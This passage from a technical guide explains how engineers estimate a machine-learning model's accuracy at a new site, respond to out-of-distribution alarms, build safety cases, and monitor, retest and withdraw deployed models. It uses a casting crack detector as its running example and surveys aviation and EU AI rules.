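After moving a system to a new site, engineers may have thousands of inputs but no reference answers. They can still try to estimate the model's accuracy from the inputs and its outputs alone. One of the simplest methods, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled examples of familiar data. If the model is right on 90% of these examples, the engineer finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 80% of the inputs at the new site, the estimated accuracy there is 80%. Other methods measure how often several models agree, or check whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.

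*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 collections of new data, using 1,444 trained models. Most did well on artificial damage such as noise and blur, the main test in earlier studies. They generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different way of collecting data.

A strong spurious correlation should make these estimates particularly misleading. The casting model that relied on dark backgrounds would classify every casting on the light conveyor as sound, with high confidence. Average thresholded confidence would give a high estimate of its accuracy even though it finds no cracks. Comparing it with other models wouldn't help if they had learned the same shortcut, because they would all agree. Yu and colleagues include collections with strong spurious correlations, such as one where nearly all the blond people in training are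 women and the test consists mostly of blond men.

A small labelled sample gives a more trustworthy estimate of accuracy than methods that use no labels. An inspector who checks 200 random castings at the new site can estimate the model's accuracy there to within about 7 percentage points, but the sample must include enough cracked castings to estimate the miss rate as well. An estimate made without labels can still help the inspector decide which site to check first.

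### What to do after an alarm

Dario and colleagues evaluate a monitor by the harm it prevents, the hazard that remains and how much it reduces the system's availability. All three depend on the fallback, which is what the system does when the monitor rejects an answer. Suppose the 10,000 inputs above are photographs of machine parts and each wrong answer costs \$5,000. The detector raises 590 alarms and catches 48 of the 238 errors. The table compares four fallbacks at invented prices.

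| Fallback | Cost per alarm | Cost of 590 alarms | Errors corrected | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the input and continue | \$0 | \$0 | 0 | \$0 |
| Use a second automatic method that corrects half the errors | \$20 | \$11,800 | 24 | \$108,200 |
| Ask an inspector, who corrects all of them | \$200 | \$118,000 | 48 | \$122,000 |
| Stop the line until an engineer has checked it | \$2,000 | \$1,180,000 | 48 | −\$940,000 |

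The inspector is the best choice here by a small margin. If an inspection cost \$230, the second method would be cheaper overall. Stopping the line would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer cost more than about \$25,000, or if the detector raised far fewer false alarms. None of the four methods addresses the other 190 errors, which never set off an alarm.

Some fallbacks have risks of their own. A car that brakes hard at every alarm may be hit from behind, and an aircraft that abandons a landing has to fly another approach with less fuel. Handing control to a person is safe only if that person has time to understand the situation. The fallback has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm, so radar is a better choice than a second camera in fog.

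The right response to an alarm can depend on its cause, which the alarm usually doesn't show. Engineers might need to clean a dirty lens or collect training data for a new type of part. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors gave similar scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar images, so engineers could use the scores to separate familiar from unfamiliar images but not to tell one kind of change from another. Simple checks, such as measuring image brightness or running a sensor's self-test, can narrow down the cause.

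Engineers also have to plan for many alarms at once. Installing a new camera, for example, makes every photograph unfamiliar to the model. Inspectors who can check 590 parts in 10,000 can't check all of them, so the plan needs a fallback for a sudden rise in alarms, such as going back to the old camera or slowing the line until inspectors can check every part.

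## Deciding on release and checking in service

After testing, engineers have to decide whether the results justify using the model. They usually argue for release in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. If the claim is that a model misses at most 1% of cracked castings, the evidence might be a test on 300 of them. Engineers then have to explain why those 300 represent the cracked castings the factory will make, which is usually harder to establish than the test result.

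### A safety case for a crack detector

Suppose engineers have retrained the casting model on more varied photographs, and the factory wants inspectors to check only the castings that the model flags. The factory makes 10,000 castings a day, of which one in 1,000 is cracked. Under its hazard analysis, at most one casting in 100,000 may reach a customer cracked. The model must therefore flag at least 99% of the cracked castings.

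The claim covers one factory, one camera and lamp, and two alloys, A and B. Castings of alloy A may be dry or oily, and those of alloy B are always dry. In each of these three conditions, the model must miss no more than 1% of cracked castings. Any photograph taken outside these conditions must go to an inspector.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Strongest objection | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
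| The reference answers are right | X-rays of 500 test castings labelled sound | X-rays can miss very fine cracks | A crack that both the label and the model missed |
| The test resembles use | Test castings from moulds and weeks absent from training | Next year's moulds may differ more | Any mould in both training and test data |
| The model misses at most 1% in each condition | At least 299 cracked castings per condition, with no misses | Castings from one mould crack alike, so they are not independent tests | An upper limit above 1% in any condition |
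| The model responds to cracks, not backgrounds | The same castings photographed on light and dark backgrounds | There may be other cues that nobody suspected | A clear effect of the background |
| Unfamiliar photographs go to an inspector | Trials with a dirty lens, a failed lamp and a third alloy | A new kind of crack may look familiar | An undetected change, or more alarms than inspectors can handle |

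The engineers should fill in the last column before they see any results. They can answer some objections with more work, such as testing more moulds and counting each as a group. They can't test next year's moulds yet, so they will have to monitor for that problem after release.

### Why a good average can't offset a failed condition

Suppose the tests give these results.

| Condition | Share of cracked castings | Missed in test | Upper 95% limit on miss rate |
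|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy A, dry | 90% | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Alloy B, dry | 8% | 0 of 450 | 0.7% |
| Alloy A, oily | 2% | 6 of 300 | 3.9% |

Weighted by share, the measured miss rate is 0.04%, far below the permitted 1%. This average is a fair estimate of how many cracked castings reach customers as long as the shares don't change. If a leaking oil pipe made every casting oily for a week, the model would miss 2% of that week's cracks, twice the permitted rate, despite its good record on dry castings.

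The release rule should therefore compare each condition with its own limit. If $U_s$ is the upper limit on the miss rate in condition $s$ and $L_s$ is the rate allowed there, release requires

$$\max_s \frac{U_s}{L_s} \le 1$$

Here the maximum is 3.9, so the model fails. The same reasoning applies to a scorecard that awards points for accuracy, speed and documentation, because good documentation doesn't make up for a missed crack.

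The factory can still release the model for dry castings only, for example by washing every casting or sending oily ones to an inspector. Because the engineers are dropping a condition after seeing its result, they must correct for multiple comparisons, which raises the requirement for each of the three conditions from 299 error-free tests to 408. Both dry conditions meet it. The factory also needs a reliable way to recognise oily castings so that it can enforce the restriction.

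### Do safety cases favour the wanted answer?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas safety engineers should look for ways in which it is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers it should have identified. It also found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case.

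Defenders of the method reply that this was a poor safety case, and that a good one records the strongest reasons to doubt each claim. The Nimrod review itself recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". The defenders' argument seems right in principle, because a written case gives critics specific claims to challenge. But the recorded objections are useful only if the people who write them have no stake in the release and can block it. If the development team writes both the claims and the objections, Leveson's criticism still applies.

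### What standards and laws require

The main guidance mostly prescribes a process and leaves engineers to derive the numerical criteria for their own system. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a voluntary method for building the safety case. Its six stages run from defining the model's role to deployment, and each produces an argument supported by evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

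In aviation, the main documents are unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

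The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in March 2024. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of the guidance in June 2026, with comments on the third issue due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the specifications, and that a second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation.

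The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, 2 August 2028. The Act requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and providers to state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. For aviation, the Act works through the sector's own law, and EASA wrote the proposed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

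| Guidance | Where the numbers come from | What engineers must do |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The developer derives them from the system's hazards | Produce an argument and evidence at each stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer derives them from the vehicle's safety requirements | Manage safety throughout the AI system's life |
| EASA's guidance | The applicant derives them from the aircraft's or service's safety objectives | Assess safety, control data and training, and monitor in service |
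| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | The system's safety assessment | Follow a controlled development process |
| EU AI Act | The provider chooses and declares them | Manage risks, govern data, test, and monitor in service |

EASA's guidance goes furthest in linking test scores to hazards. Applicants have to list the ways the model can fail and choose metrics that give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability. They then add a margin for the difference between performance on training data and on new data. EASA warns that the resulting error figures are averages, so applicants also have to study the operating conditions where errors are high and reduce the risk there. EASA acknowledges that it is still difficult to relate probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis.

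EASA will initially not accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, however well they score. The sign detector could be eligible if it only informs a pilot, which is a level D use, but not if it helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself.

The evidence required also depends on how much people rely on the output. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The crack detector would not be exempt under similar rules, because nobody would check the castings it passes.

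### Recording answers without acting on them

Before relying on a model, engineers can run it in trial operation, often called shadow mode. The model receives real inputs and the engineers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them. In the factory, inspectors would keep checking every casting without seeing the model's answers, which might influence theirs. The model's mistakes would then do no harm, and the photographs would come from the real production line.

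Evidence about rare conditions accumulates slowly this way. The factory makes about ten cracked castings a day and only 2% of them are oily, so collecting 299 oily cracked castings would take about four years. Engineers would have to prepare some deliberately. A crack that both the inspectors and the model miss goes unrecorded unless someone X-rays a sample of castings.

A trial can't fully show what will happen once people rely on the model. Inspectors may become less careful when they see only flagged castings. In a car trial where the model runs without controlling the car, its output may be to brake when the human driver does not. From then on, the camera records a different scene from the one that braking would have produced.

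### Separate evidence for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to use the records from trial operation. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. If a detector has found $r$ people in a situation and missed $s$, the estimated share it finds (its recall) and the uncertainty are

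$$\text{recall} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, the estimated recall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1, its maximum. Each new result updates the estimates only for the situations in which it may have occurred. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true rates. This is a limited check, since the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions and the situation was always known. They then tested an object detector on street photographs, though not in a real trial operation. These are some of its results for detecting people.

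| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure almost matches the one for clear days and hides the failure in fog. If the detector had found all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, its overall recall would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Although 22 is a small sample, a 95% interval for the recall there runs only from about 10% to 43%. (Some of the 22 may appear in the same photographs, which would make the true interval wider.)

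Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is clearly too low, and testing more where recall looks adequate but is uncertain. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. That seems wrong, because even a recall of 43% is far below the detector's recall in clear weather. Engineers should restrict use in those conditions now and collect more data.

They also combine the situations into a new overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The recall is still 65.3% because the weights come from the same photographs, but the uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total. At 0.0017, it would probably still worry few readers, so the separate rows are much more useful than the new overall estimate.

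The method depends on identifying the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues tested this by deliberately assigning some clear-day results to other situations, and concluded that such errors blur the differences between situations without creating false confidence. Their formulas suggest that the errors are more dangerous for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, were counted under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall for that situation would rise from 25% to about 51%. Its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the wrong figure look better supported.

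The method makes other assumptions that Herd and colleagues acknowledge:

- The failure rate is constant within each situation. If the detector mostly misses people in dark clothing at night, the estimate for night hides this.
- All misses are equally serious, whether the person is near or far away.
- Old results count as much as new ones, even if the model's performance has changed.
- The list of situations is complete. A situation that nobody listed has no row in the table.

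Finer situations would help with the first assumption, but, as with combinations of subgroups, most of them would have hardly any data.

### Monitoring after release

Once the factory relies on the model, it gets reference answers mainly for the castings the model flags. From these it can count false alarms but not missed cracks, which are in castings the model passed. A customer may discover a missed crack only months later, when the factory has shipped many thousands more castings.

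Engineers therefore have to sample the accepted castings. A random sample can reveal a serious failure, but confirming the original limit of one cracked casting in 100,000 passed would take about 300,000 X-rays without a crack, or more than eight years at 100 a day. X-raying more of the castings that scored just below the alarm threshold should find missed cracks sooner. Engineers still need some random X-rays, because the model may also give cracked castings scores far below the threshold.

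The engineers can also send known cracked castings down the line. If the miss rate has risen to 5%, the model has a 92% chance of missing at least one in a weekly run of 50. The engineers must never train the model on these castings, and should replace some regularly so that the set includes new kinds of crack.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. Engineers can detect it before any reference answers arrive by tracking image brightness or the share of castings flagged, though neither shows whether accuracy has fallen. Recent results also need to be counted separately. If a model missed 1% of its first 10,000 known cracks and 5% of the next 1,000, its miss rate over the whole period would be only 1.4%, so a table that gives old results full weight would hide most of the change.

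EASA requires applicants to decide before release which data to record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The records should cover accidents and near misses as well as routine performance. Incident reports help engineers find unexpected failures, but they can't give a failure rate because people report only what they notice. Each report should include the original input and the versions of the model and sensor so engineers can reproduce the failure.

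### Retesting after a change

How much to retest depends on what changed. EASA's guidance distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved system:

- If the model moves to another site, such as a second airport, engineers check the new operating conditions, collect and label data for them, and repeat most of the training and verification work.
- If it gets a new task, such as detecting drones instead of aircraft, they repeat nearly everything.
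- If they change the software used to develop it, they can keep the data but must repeat the training and verification work.
- If it moves to different computing hardware, they can usually keep the data and the training evidence, but have to verify the model on the new hardware.

A new camera in the factory can change every photograph, so engineers should treat it like a new site. They should run the full set of release tests on a retrained model and also test it on every failure found in service, using new examples if the original ones are now in the training data.

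Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models that another company can update without notice. After an update, the evidence in the safety case may describe a model that is no longer in use. Owners of these applications can reduce this risk by requiring a fixed version in the contract, or by running their critical tests every day and stopping use if the results change.

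### When to withdraw a model

Service can reveal faults that extensive testing missed, as it did for Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions. It updated its fleet over the following weeks and filed a recall of the earlier software in February 2024, covering 444 vehicles.

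A table of results by weather and time of day would not have exposed this weakness, because the problem was an unusual object. The second collision also shows why a monthly review is too slow for some failures. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so after the first collision the others were likely to make the same mistake with the same truck.

The criteria for withdrawing a model should therefore be set before release, and a named person should have the authority to apply them immediately. For the crack detector, a cracked casting reaching a customer could trigger a return to full manual inspection until engineers know the cause. A lamp failure or a change of camera could also trigger a return to manual inspection.

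For the weekly run of 50 known cracked castings, the factory has to choose how many misses should stop the model. Suppose its normal miss rate is 0.2%. Stopping after one miss would catch a rise to 5% in 92% of weeks, but would also stop a normal model about five times a year. Stopping only after two misses in the same week would cut these false stops to about one every four years, but would catch the rise in only 72% of weeks. If a missed crack could kill someone, the factory should stop after one miss and accept the extra false stops.
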